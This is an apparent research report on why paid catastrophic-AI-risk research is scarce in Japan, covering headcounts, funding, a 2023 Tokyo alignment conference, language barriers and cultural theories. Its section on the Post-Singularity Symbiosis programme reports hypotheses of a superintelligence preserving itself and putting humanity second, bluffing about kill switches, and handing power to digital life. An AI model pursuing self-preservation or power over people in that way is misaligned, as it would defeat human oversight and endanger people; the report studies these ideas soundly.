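# Why research on catastrophic AI risk stayed small in Japan

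## How small the field is, and how to test an explanation

Researchers on catastrophic AI risk study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass harm or escape human control, and how to prevent it. The best-known branch of the field is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how models reach their answers, or work on rules for the companies that build them. Much of the work happens in the United States and Britain, in non-profits, university groups, government institutes and frontier labs, which are companies whose general-purpose models are among the most capable in the world.

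Japan has had little part in research on catastrophic AI risk. It has about 703,000 researchers, behind only China and the United States. It belongs to the G7, and in February 2024 it opened a government body, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). Outside that institute, hardly anyone in Japan is paid to study how AI could cause a catastrophe.

People who know the Japanese scene offer several reasons. Most of the literature is in English. University hiring discourages work on new subjects, and large companies keep their graduate hires until retirement. Many of the field's early recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and from the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong, but both have few followers in Japan. Japan also has no frontier AI lab. Two rival explanations are Japanese culture and the design of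 public research funding. Judging between them requires first measuring how much smaller the field is in Japan than elsewhere, then agreeing on what a good explanation would have to do.

### Two kinds of AI safety

"AI safety" also covers trustworthy machine learning, which is research on the robustness, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. Much of this work is unconnected to catastrophe. Japan has plenty of researchers in this field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a table of publication counts from a data project at Georgetown University, lists 931 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024 that Japanese organisations contributed to. That is about 2% of the world total and puts Japan tenth. Japan's output grew by 130% over the period, close to the British and German rates.

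The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety broadly. Its first count of this kind, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias among the notable clusters. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown researchers had deliberately gone beyond existential risk. A typical Japanese contribution is a paper by Maaya Sakata and Kazuto Fukuchi, which the AI centre of RIKEN, the national research institute, announced for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) (RIKEN AIP, 2026). It studies classifiers whose balance between fairness and accuracy can still change after training. Unequal treatment by a classifier is a different problem from losing control of a very capable system.

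The two kinds of work overlap. Someone who studies how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs may be doing both at once. This makes Japan's position odder, because the country already has people with many of the right technical skills.

Koichi Takahashi, a RIKEN scientist who chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit of researchers, drew much the same line in a June 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024). He put bias, copyright, privacy and fake news on one side, and AI-assisted biological attacks, autonomous weapons and uncontrollable AI on the other. He said the main focus had been on the first group, the immediate risks, and that Japanese researchers had "only a minor presence" in alignment, but he gave no count. He was also presenting his own organisation as part of the remedy, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

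### Counting the people

AI Safety Tokyo is a volunteer group that began in January 2023 and runs seminars and conferences, mostly in English. In a funding proposal written after the group's first year, its founder claimed to have started as "the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety", adding that this was "to my knowledge, after some light research".

The founder's remark is wrong if it means that nobody in Japan had thought about the problem, but it is closer to the truth as a description of how hard it was to find anyone who wanted to make a career of it. Takahashi had written a paper in 2018 on scenarios for future machine intelligence. In March 2023, two months after the group began, a two-day alignment workshop in Tokyo was expected to draw 30 to 40 participants. The Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details* lists RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Ritsumeikan University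 among their affiliations. These people had jobs in other subjects, and some had come to find out what alignment was.

The fullest count, *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan*, is much more recent. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, published it in August 2026 after spending about 120 hours on the finances of Japanese groups. The list, leaving out J-AISI, is as follows:

| Group | People | Money | Work |
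|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | about 35 researchers | almost none | technical research, some of it presented at ICML and ICLR |
| Independent researchers | about 25 | almost none | technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | almost none | monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | almost none | monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers |
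| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | outreach to the general public |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | about half a salary | a course in technical AI safety |
| Other groups | about 25 part-time volunteers | almost none | student chapters, hackathons, translation, events |

Koskinen puts the paid total at 2.5 full-time equivalents (FTE), which count part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. The two paid positions visible in the list make up 1.5 FTE, and both are for outreach and teaching. By this count, paid research outside J-AISI may therefore amount to one full-time job or less.

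Koskinen runs one of the groups in the table and was writing an appeal for $2.1 million. Such an appeal works best if the pool of willing researchers looks large and the payroll looks tiny, so any bias would exaggerate the gap between them. Koskinen declares this interest and has published the spreadsheet behind the estimates. The headcounts also probably overlap. One engineer who replied to the post does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches the curriculum that TARA Tokyo runs, so could be counted in two rows.

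That reply, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026), also shows that Koskinen's list is incomplete. Its author's main job is at a Tokyo startup under contract to J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for evaluating frontier models. This is paid work on dangerous AI, but the list omits the startup, as well as the hours that professors spend on alignment while a university pays them for something else. The figure of 2.5 is best read as the number of salaries that Japan's AI safety groups can pay.

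### How much of the gap is a small AI base

Organisations working on AI safety worldwide had an estimated 1,100 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Both totals come from lists of organisations, which leave out a number of Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety, but include some staff at broader institutes who work on other things. Koskinen's figure of 2.5 FTE is about 0.2% of the 2025 total.

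A country with few AI researchers of any kind would have few in this field too, so we also need to know Japan's share of machine learning as a whole. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts authors by country at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. China has 12,046 entries, the United States 9,058, South Korea 1,120 and Australia, in eighth place, 455. Japan is not in the top eight, so it has at most 455 entries. The top eight have more than 26,000 in total, so Japan's share is at most about 1.7%.

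RIKEN AIP (2025) had 46 of the roughly 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted that year, or 0.9%. This is a rough lower limit for Japan's share, because other Japanese institutions also had papers. One figure counts authors and the other counts papers, so they give only a loose range for the true share. Japan's share was in a similar range at other conferences. ICLR (2025) recorded 213 participants from Japan among 11,039, or 1.9%, in a year when the meeting was in Singapore, a short journey away. At AAAI, another large AI conference, 37 of 1,589 papers in 2020, or 2.3%, had a first author from a Japanese institution.

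Suppose Japan does between 0.9% and 1.7% of the world's machine-learning research. If its researchers took up catastrophic risk at the worldwide rate, Japan would have between 10 and 19 full-time equivalents (FTE) working on it, but it has 2.5.

A comparison with South Korea shows how much the small base contributes. If Japan had South Korea's share of NeurIPS author entries, about 4.2%, it would have about 46 FTE at the worldwide rate. That share is a modest benchmark, since South Korea has less than half of Japan's population.

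| | If Japan's share is 1.7% | If Japan's share is 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| FTE with South Korea's base, at the worldwide rate | 46 | 46 |
| FTE with Japan's own base, at the worldwide rate | 19 | 10 |
| FTE in Koskinen's count | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shortfall from the small base | 2.4 times | 4.6 times |
| Shortfall from the low share working on catastrophe | 7.6 times | 4 times |

The two shortfalls multiply to about 18 in either column. Towards the upper end of the range for Japan's share, the low rate of work on catastrophe is clearly the bigger shortfall. At the lower end, the two are about equal. An explanation of why Japan has so little catastrophic risk research therefore has to at least partly explain why it has so little machine learning.

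This comparison depends partly on who is counted. The worldwide tally includes about 135 people at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, while the Japanese figure leaves out J-AISI. Removing those 135 lowers the expected number for Japan to between 9 and 16, which still leaves a wide gap. Including J-AISI makes a bigger difference. It had 31 staff in April 2026, and if even eight of them did work that belongs in this field, Japan would reach the bottom of its expected range. Five uncounted jobs at startups would triple the Japanese figure of 2.5.

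If the roughly 60 researchers who work unpaid, either at Shiba AI Lab or independently, each gave one day a week, they would add up to 12 FTE, about what a country with Japan's AI base would be expected to have. This comparison makes Japan look better than it should, because the worldwide count leaves out most volunteers in other countries. Still, it suggests that the evidence is much stronger for a shortage of salaried jobs than for a shortage of interested people.

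### Five steps into the field

A researcher who ends up in this field has passed through five steps: hearing of the problem, learning enough to work on it, finding a post, being paid, and staying. Finding a post and being paid are separate steps because researchers in Japan often have one without the other. Shiba AI Lab, for example, gives a researcher colleagues, projects and an affiliation, but no salary.

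There is some evidence for each step, nearly all of it from organisers.

Koskinen writes that catastrophic AI risks are "almost unheard of" among politicians and the general public in Japan. By AI Safety Tokyo's third year, 100 people had each spent at least two hours in its seminar discussions. ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace in mid-2024.

**Learning.** AI Safety Tokyo held 47 weekly study groups in its first year. Fifty-two people came, 31 of them more than once. There is now also a more demanding 14-week course in technical AI safety, and the engineer who replied to Koskinen reports teaching its curriculum to more than 20 students in Tokyo.

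AI Safety Tokyo draws mostly mid-career professionals and academics. In its later progress report, the group wrote that many regular members wanted careers in AI safety and lacked only good job openings in Japan. It also appealed for university staff to supervise doctoral students on the subject.

**Being paid.** Here the number is 2.5, and by Koskinen's account the larger grant applications of the past year all failed.

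Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for six months, could not get funding and left the field. Koskinen guesses that the true number is two to four times that, which would mean 24 to 48 departures, compared with about 60 safety researchers in Japan now.

Organisers meet only the people who turn up, so their evidence will make losses at the later steps look large and losses at the first step look small, whatever the truth is. This can make the steps look like a pipeline that works until the money runs out. A doctoral student in Osaka who has never come across the argument, or who read about it once and thought it was science fiction, does not appear in attendance records. The leavers Koskinen describes had also learned of the problem before they reached Japan, so their departure is little evidence of how Japanese researchers hear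 about it.

### Four tests

The rest of the report puts each explanation to the same four tests.

An explanation can be tested if it identifies the step at which people are lost. "Japan is conservative" could apply to any step, so it predicts nothing. The claim that researchers cannot read the literature predicts losses at the first two steps. Finding many people in Japan who have read the literature but have no job in the field would count against it.

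*Does the proposed cause affect this research more than other AI research?* Short contracts, low academic pay and slow hiring affect image recognition researchers as much as alignment researchers. These conditions may help to explain why Japan's share of machine learning is under 2%. They cannot explain why, by the arithmetic above, the share working on catastrophic risk is another four to eight times too low, unless something makes them worse for newcomers to this subject. A new field might well suffer more from such conditions because it has no senior professors to protect its juniors, but this needs evidence.

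*Does it fit the growth since 2023?* Japan went from a founder who knew of no one else to the groups in the table and, by Koskinen's count, about 80 events in a year. The Japanese language and lifetime employment changed little in that time. They could still have held the field back, but something else must explain its growth, and the obvious candidate is the worldwide boom in AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of papers at AI conferences, found that AI safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. AI Safety Tokyo's founder also wrote that the group "cannot take full credit" because language models had made safety a global concern. A good explanation should also account for why Japan gained many volunteers but hardly any paid jobs.

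An explanation for Japan's small field can be tested against other countries with the same condition. South Korea and Singapore are the natural comparisons. The Emerging Technology Observatory ranks Japan tenth by number of safety articles, and neither South Korea nor Singapore is in the top ten. Both are in the top ten for highly cited articles, but Japan is not. If one of them shares a condition with Japan and has still built a larger field of catastrophic risk research, that condition is not enough on its own to keep a field small. It might still help keep a field small in combination with other conditions, and two comparison countries are too few to rule that out.

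## The 2023 alignment conference in Tokyo and the English-language barrier

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk is in English, which many people in Japan read slowly. If this keeps the field small, the effect should show when Japanese researchers first encounter the subject. A group of them did so in March 2023 at a two-day conference in Tokyo, and the organisers later published a frank account of what went wrong.

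### Two days in Kudanshita

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience, hosted the Japan AI Alignment Conference. Both companies thought safety research in Japan and the West had developed mostly separately. The first morning opened with a conversation between Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donates to AI safety, and Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, followed by half an hour each on alignment and Japanese safety research. On the second day participants gave their own talks, including one on the arguments for misalignment and others on machine consciousness and sentience. The organisers kept the last afternoon for research proposals, careers and funding. They had also written a short memo, in English and Japanese, on how AI safety differs from AI alignment.

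According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the company thought the conference would most likely introduce it to two or three sharp researchers who wanted to work on alignment. At best, it hoped to start a conversation in Japan that would continue without outside help. It had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. The organisers turned several others away. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker from the effective altruism movement, covered the costs, and one employee spent a little over half their time for three months on the preparation.

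In a survey after the conference, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they now knew more about alignment, and most respondents said they felt a sense of urgency and wanted to shift their research towards the problem. Western participants tended to find the event less useful, and one did not find it useful at all.

These answers should be discounted somewhat. Conjecture does not report how many people replied, and guests who have just spent a weekend with their hosts are likely to answer generously. Araya also chose the Japanese invitees from among its contacts, so Japanese AI researchers in general may not share their enthusiasm. On the other hand, the conference clashed with an internal event at RIKEN, which kept away some RIKEN researchers who had wanted to come.

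Everyone at the conference spoke English, though some were much less comfortable in it than others. The organisers blamed themselves for much of the difficulty. Their introduction to alignment had been too quick and too technical, and participants had wanted more of the subject's history. They wished they had used plainer language, asked speakers to slow down, put Japanese on the slides and invited more bilingual people who already understood alignment. They attributed another part of the difficulty to Buddhist and Shinto assumptions about machines, but that explanation is cultural and would apply equally to a talk in perfect Japanese.

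Participants also spent a lot of time on the word "alignment", which translates poorly. Some argued that this made a "misaligned" AI harder to picture and could slow the growth of a community under that name. Japanese writers now generally borrow the English word, written phonetically as アライメント. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]*, for instance, uses the borrowed word when it lists alignment and safety research among its work. The word is probably more a nuisance than a barrier, since Japanese readers have to learn what it means, but so do English speakers new to this sense of "alignment".

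### What followed, and the founding of ALIGN

The conference had some quick results. Participants and two community organisers set up a Slack group chat called AI Alignment Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members. Some people started translating alignment texts into Japanese. Conjecture was in talks with two researchers about projects, and Araya had hired at least one person to work on alignment full time.

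Conjecture doubted that this proved much and thought the evidence fitted two possible worlds. In "World A", a few bright students and companies would chat about alignment for a while, but the conversation might stop growing and add nothing to the field. In "World B", the group would grow and produce valuable work. Conjecture thought it should probably not run more events of this kind if Japan turned out to be in World A.

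The years since look more like World B, at least as far as conversation goes. The main Japanese-language successor is ALIGN, whose leadership overlaps with the conference's. Kanai is a co-founder, and the directors include Hiroshi Yamakawa, who spoke at the conference, and Ippei Fujisawa, a researcher at Araya.

ALIGN's founding date is uncertain. In slides for a talk on 30 June 2024, its chair, Takahashi, gave the date as September 2024, which was still in the future. The group was clearly already active, because the same slides list webinars, study groups and a contest for scenarios about superintelligence that ALIGN ran with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. September 2024 may be the date of the public launch, since the slides also list a flagship event for 9 September 2024 and ALIGN did hold a symposium to celebrate its establishment. It could also be a mistake for September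 2023.

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) does research as well as outreach. One project in 2024 used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to identify when a language model learns structure in its training data. Another looked for the conditions under which a society of humans, ordinary AI systems and superintelligent ones could remain stable. ALIGN had more than 290 community members by June 2025, according to slides by Hayashi (2025), one of its directors. Takahashi had counted about 100 a year earlier but included only active members of its Slack workspace, so the true growth may be smaller than the two figures suggest. In January 2026, ALIGN added a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis", or coexistence between humans and AI.

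It is hard to say how much of this the conference caused. Takahashi and Yamakawa were already thinking about advanced AI before the conference, AI Safety Tokyo had started two months earlier, and ChatGPT was drawing attention to the subject everywhere. The conference most plausibly helped people who were already interested find each other. This fits the survey, in which respondents rated networking as the most valuable part.

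The conference did much less to create paid work. The hire at Araya is the only job that Conjecture reported, and Araya does not appear in Koskinen's 2026 list of Japanese groups. Either that job has ended or it is one of the company jobs that the list leaves out.

### How good is Japan's English?

EF, a Swiss language-education company, publishes the best-known international ranking of English proficiency. In the 2026 edition, Japan came 86th of 117 countries and regions, with 450 points out of 800 against an average of 485 (Ginanjar 2026, *Kemampuan Bahasa Inggris Anak Muda Jepang Terus Menurun, Usia 18-20 Tahun Terendah*, citing Kyodo). This slight improvement moved Japan from the "very low" band to "low". South Korea and China are well ahead. In Japan, people aged 31 to 40 did best. Those aged 18 to 20 did worst, and their scores have fallen markedly since 2015, which is a bad sign for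 research on catastrophic AI risk because the field recruits many of its members as students.

The ranking is a rough guide at best. It covers the 2.3 million people who took EF's tests, who are not a random sample of any country, and EF sells English lessons. Japan rose ten places by gaining only four points, so small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. More importantly, the average test-taker is a poor stand-in for a machine-learning researcher, who has been reading English papers since graduate school.

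The scores for separate skills are more useful. In the 2025 edition, EF gave Japan 454 for reading, 437 for listening, 394 for writing and 393 for speaking. Someone with this profile will find an article easier than a seminar or a grant application. Such gaps are common, though. Les News Eco's *Le baromètre du niveau d’anglais à travers le monde* (2026), a press release from EF, reports a gap of 81 points between reading and speaking in France, compared with 61 in Japan the year before.

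The ranking also doesn't measure how much poor English hinders a scientist. The best source on that is *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, for which Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists, 294 of them Japanese. They asked how long each scientist had spent on their latest English paper and talk, then compared eight nationalities. They grouped Japan with Bangladesh and Nepal as countries with low English proficiency.

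| Activity | Extra cost for researchers from low-proficiency countries, compared with native speakers |
|---|---|
| Reading a paper, early career | 91% more time |
| Writing a paper, early career | 30% more time |
| Preparing a talk | 38% more time |
| Rejection of a paper because of its English, early career | 36% had experienced it, against 14% |

"Early career" in this table means researchers with one published paper in English. Experienced researchers no longer needed extra time to write, but they still needed extra time to read. Amano and colleagues estimate that a doctoral student could lose up to 19 working days a year to slower reading alone.

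The survey relied on people's memory of how long they had spent, and its results for environmental science may not apply to computer science. Everyone in the sample had already published in English, so the survey missed those who had given up, which would make the burden look too small. Researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency took longer over their writing and talks than those in Japan's lower-proficiency group. Amano and colleagues suspect that in poor countries only people with good English become scientists. This would lower the average for Japan's group, so the true Japanese figures could be higher.

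### Reading, talking and applying

A newcomer to this field needs English to read the literature, discuss it with other people and, if they want to be paid from abroad, apply for funding.

Much of the early writing on alignment consists of long forum posts, and little of it was in Japanese in 2023. When ALIGN announced an introductory course for July 2024, sixteen months after the conference, Takahashi described it as the first in Japanese. Other Japanese material has also been appearing. *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial General Intelligence* (Okamoto, 2023), a report on whether artificial general intelligence should have rights, came out in a series of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Okamoto later argued in *法律学としての AI アライメント* ("AI alignment as legal science") that Japan's legal scholars should treat alignment as a branch of their own subject. These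 are original contributions, but they do not replace the standard arguments and experiments that a new researcher needs to know.

The extra time needed to read in English is easy to exaggerate. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a popular entry course, asks for two to three hours of reading and writing a week for six weeks. If all of that were reading, and it took a Japanese beginner 91% longer, they would spend about four to six hours a week. That would add 11 to 16 hours over the whole course, or roughly two working days. This wouldn't stop anyone who seriously wants a career in the field, but it might well put off somebody who is only curious, and most people who enter a new field start out that way.

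Half of the BlueDot course is discussion, in two-hour video calls with about eight other people. Fellowships and conferences depend even more on conversation. Amano and colleagues found larger effects here. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers, whom they counted together, often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks. In the low-proficiency group, more than 65% of early-career researchers often or always had trouble explaining their work confidently in English.

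Until ALIGN started, the regular place for newcomers to discuss AI safety in Tokyo was an English-speaking group, AI Safety Tokyo (which writes its name as AI Safety 東京). Its stated mission is to get academics, students and professionals in Japan working on AI safety. On its web page, the group introduces itself in English under a Japanese heading that means "self-introduction".

By AI Safety Tokyo's third year, 100 people had spent at least two hours in its seminars. ALIGN, where much of the discussion is in Japanese, had 290 members by mid-2025. This suggests that some people were waiting to discuss the subject in their own language. But the two figures are only loosely comparable. Joining an online workspace takes far less time than attending a seminar, so the difference may be due more to effort than to language.

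The evidence is thinnest on grant applications. Amano and colleagues did not ask about them, so the 30% penalty for writing papers is only a rough guide. At the end of the 2023 conference, some participants still did not know where to look for funding, so the quality of their English was not yet the problem. Writing the application in English is also a small part of the difficulty that comes with foreign funding.

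### What machine translation has changed

Nearly all this evidence is older than the tools people now use. Amano and colleagues ran their survey in 2021 and found little use of machine translation in any of the eight countries. The Tokyo conference ended two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Language models can now translate a long forum post into readable Japanese in seconds, for almost nothing, and correct or draft an application in English. Reading English material and writing in English must have become much easier, though measuring the change would require repeating the survey.

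A reader who relies on translation still has to learn that the posts exist and work out which of several thousand are worth translating. Translation has also helped less with conversation than with reading. Software can now translate live speech, but a participant in a fast discussion among eight people still has to break in at the right moment and be remembered afterwards by someone who might offer them a job.

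Machine translation only partly overcame the language barrier in one exchange on an English-language forum. In 2023 a Japanese reader asked there how to promote alignment in Japan, and one reply included a Japanese translation by ChatGPT. The reader answered through a translation program about a year and a half later and apologised, saying that poor English had caused the delay. By then ALIGN existed and the reader could discuss the subject in Japanese.

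Employers also appear to think that translation software has limits. ETS's *81% of Global Employers Say AI Is Increasing the Need for English* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 human-resources managers in 17 countries, about six in ten of whom said that AI cannot make up for weak English. In Japan, 89% said that AI makes English more necessary (Shiozaki, 2026, *Eighty-nine percent of HR leaders in Japan say AI integration increases*). Managers' opinions about office work are weak evidence about research, and ETS has an interest in the result because it sells English tests.

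### Why would this subject suffer more than others?

Japanese machine-learning researchers already publish in English, at NeurIPS and elsewhere, and anyone who can write a NeurIPS paper can read a forum post. Poor English may help explain why Japan has a small share of machine learning as a whole, but it does not explain why so few of those researchers work on catastrophic risk, unless English matters more in this subject than in the rest of the field.

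The English-language barrier may have held back alignment research in Japan more than other AI research. Someone who works on image recognition can keep up through conference papers, which follow a standard layout and turn up in ordinary searches. The early arguments about alignment appeared in long essays on LessWrong and similar sites. These were harder to read than a methods section because they were full of thought experiments, private vocabulary and references to older posts. It helped a great deal to have a friend or a reading group to explain which posts mattered, but the people who could do this were mostly in California and Britain.

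The conference gives this account some support. The Japanese participants could follow two days of discussion in English, and the posts had been free to read for years. A few already understood alignment well, but nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about it at the event. Their English was already good enough to read the literature, but it took an invitation from Araya to get them to engage with it. Personal contact has continued to matter. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, visited Tokyo for a later safety conference and afterwards gave a talk to ALIGN at the invitation of its chief operating officer, Ryuichi Maruyama.

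If contact is what matters, though, the "English-language barrier" is partly a matter of distance from people in the field. A researcher in Osaka with perfect English and no friends in the field could have missed the subject just as easily. We can't use the conference to separate the effects of language and distance, because it offered contact and explanation together, and only to people who spoke English.

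The language explanation has also become less convincing with time. *Whose Safety?* found that AI safety, broadly defined, has become a common topic at the main AI conferences. Japanese researchers now encounter it where they publish, in the kind of English they write themselves. Translation has also made the old forum posts easier to read. If language had been the main obstacle, paid research in Japan should have grown quickly after 2023. Instead, the number of volunteers grew, as one would expect if hearing and learning about the problem had become easier but something else kept people from being paid.

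The two main groups differ in how much they use English, but by Koskinen's count both have almost no money. ALIGN holds much of its discussion in Japanese and has scientists from RIKEN and the University of Tokyo on its board. AI Safety Tokyo works mostly in English, so its regular members can read the literature and write to foreign funders without a translator. English ability may still determine who wins fellowships abroad, but the shortage of salaries affects both groups, so it needs another explanation.

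## The claim that Japanese culture does not fear AI

The organisers of the 2023 Tokyo conference partly blamed the field's small size on Buddhist and Shinto ideas, which they thought lead many Japanese people to expect harmony with machines. On this view, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be conscious and would share human aims without anyone having to arrange it, so people who believe this have little reason to work on alignment.

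This explanation could account better than the language barrier for the low share of Japanese machine-learning researchers who study catastrophic risk. A belief that superintelligence will be kind would discourage work on catastrophe but not on image recognition. If the explanation is right, people hear the argument for catastrophic risk and dismiss it before they learn much more.

### Friendly robots and abstract arguments

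Supporters of the explanation usually point to religion and fiction. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) describes the common versions before testing them. One is that Christianity separates things that have souls from things that don't, whereas in Buddhism spirits may live in any object, which puts humans and machines closer together. Another is that Western films often have robots trying to take over the world, while in manga a good robot may fight a human villain or another robot. One reader of the organisers' account added that many stories about Astro Boy, Osamu Tezuka's robot hero, are about civil rights for robots.

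Allen (2026), in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, finds the Shinto theory somewhat Orientalist. Allen points out that AI is popular with many Americans too, and nobody explains that by Puritan ideas of good and evil. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but the theory could still be true.

Harold Godsoe, a lawyer who helped found AI Safety Tokyo and chairs the city's rationalist group, suspected instead that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on in Japan, however well translated. Godsoe was replying to a 2023 forum question, *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* An abstract argument starts from general premises and concludes that there is a small chance of one very specific disaster, which urgently needs to be prevented. Godsoe thought Japanese audiences would respond better to a contextual argument, which starts from the same premises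 but concludes that there is a high chance of social disruption and an urgent need to find out more. Another commenter agreed, having just spent a weekend talking about AI safety without meeting anyone who had run a safety-critical system such as a nuclear plant.

Godsoe's claim is about how Japanese people weigh arguments, and it doesn't depend on their liking robots. Organisers could act on it by changing their talks. The evidence is thin, as Godsoe admitted. The main example was that the European Union legislates against abstract problems such as bias, while Japan prefers a flexible approach to regulation that changes with the technology. But a simpler explanation for Japan's light regulation is that the government fears falling behind. It warned in its 2025 AI plan that the country "cannot afford to fall behind", according to *AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace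 Foundation. Godsoe also wrote that "perhaps most of the world" does not approach problems abstractly. If so, the preference for concrete arguments can't explain why Japan has fewer researchers than other countries.

### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Both claims can be checked against a Japanese research programme called Post-Singularity Symbiosis. Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi, both ALIGN directors, proposed it in 2024 with Yoshinori Okamoto, who writes on AI and law. The "singularity" is the point when AI overtakes human intelligence and begins to transform the world.

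In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and is hard to stop, and that humans will not be able to control it as they wish. Yamakawa also assumes that any superintelligence that lasts will try to preserve its own software and hardware, based on Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's argument that survival is useful for achieving almost any goal. On these assumptions, it will probably put humanity second, with potentially devastating results. Yamakawa allows that superintelligence could take more than a century, that humanity might decide to stop developing it, or that someone might discover a way to control it. The proposed research programme is meant to prepare for the case where none of this happens.

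Its research falls into three areas. The first is the analysis of superintelligence, where Yamakawa proposes simulating societies of AI agents to see what values they develop and what would make them unstable, and estimating when humans would stop being useful to them. The second, guidance, would look for ways to encourage altruism in a superintelligence and keep its early growth stable. One idea is to bluff that humanity has kill switches, though Yamakawa warns that such tactics could destroy trust. The third, human enhancement, covers how people could adapt, including by finding a purpose in life without work, building decentralised institutions and settling space.

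Most of this counts as catastrophic AI risk research, because its aim is to prevent mass harm. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) refers to "catastrophic risks", and Okamoto, commenting on Yamakawa's proposal, described the programme as an attempt to lower existential risk from a different angle than conventional alignment. Yamakawa asks what to do if humans have already lost control of AI, whereas most alignment researchers try to prevent that loss.

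Even that difference is smaller than it sounds. When Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a reader objected that nobody could coexist as an equal with a superintelligence without first solving alignment. Another reader replied that the manifesto implied more work on alignment and also looked for ways humanity might keep something of value if full control failed. The objection applies to the guidance work, since any reliable way of making a superintelligence altruistic would itself be an alignment method. It applies less to research on how people could adapt.

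Some related work is harder to classify. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose handing power to a society of digital life so that life can last forever. Many researchers on catastrophic risk would regard a permanent transfer of power away from humans as one of the catastrophes they want to prevent.

The programme fits badly with the idea that Japanese researchers expect AI to be aligned by default. In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024), Yamakawa takes account of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a cruel one. *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024) treats benevolence as something researchers should try to bring about. Yamakawa takes his most pessimistic premises from Bostrom, Omohundro and other English-language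 writers familiar to alignment researchers.

Culture appears to have had more influence on the remedy. Yamakawa writes that the programme "will undoubtedly be influenced by Japanese culture", although the three-author version describes the field as independent of any culture. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity", 2024), Yamakawa argues that humans should recognise superintelligent systems as rights holders and that each side should adjust to the other, which he calls "mutual alignment". The Japanese reader who asked the 2023 forum question later wrote that an animist and polytheist background had led them to wonder how humans and advanced AI could flourish together.

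The programme is also hard to reconcile with Godsoe's argument, because it includes research on threats from extraterrestrial intelligence, and few subjects are more abstract. Japanese research on abstract threats is not a recent import either. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) presents in English Takahashi's 2018 scenarios for superintelligence, which public grants partly supported. But these few researchers chose the subject, and a Japanese scientist who thought superintelligence would be harmless would have had no reason to write such papers. Surveys are therefore a better guide to how common that belief is.

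### What studies of robots found

Most research comparing Japanese and foreign attitudes is about robots. In an early study, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues surveyed Dutch, Chinese and Japanese participants and found, against their own expectations, that the Japanese were not especially positive about robots.

The larger 2007 study had 467 participants from seven countries. They rated 14 statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The statements covered interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and robots having emotions. A typical statement about society was a worry that robots would be a bad influence on children. Higher scores in this table mean more negative attitudes.

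| Country | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions | Social influence, without robot fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 2.40 |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 3.06 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 3.25 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| Mexico (21 people) | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 3.47 |

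Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were worried about robots' effect on society, and particularly about robots with emotions. The averages support this only weakly. Japan had the most negative score on emotions, but it differed significantly only from Germany, and that result was borderline. On social influence, the part of the questionnaire closest to fear of AI, Japan was the third least negative of the seven countries.

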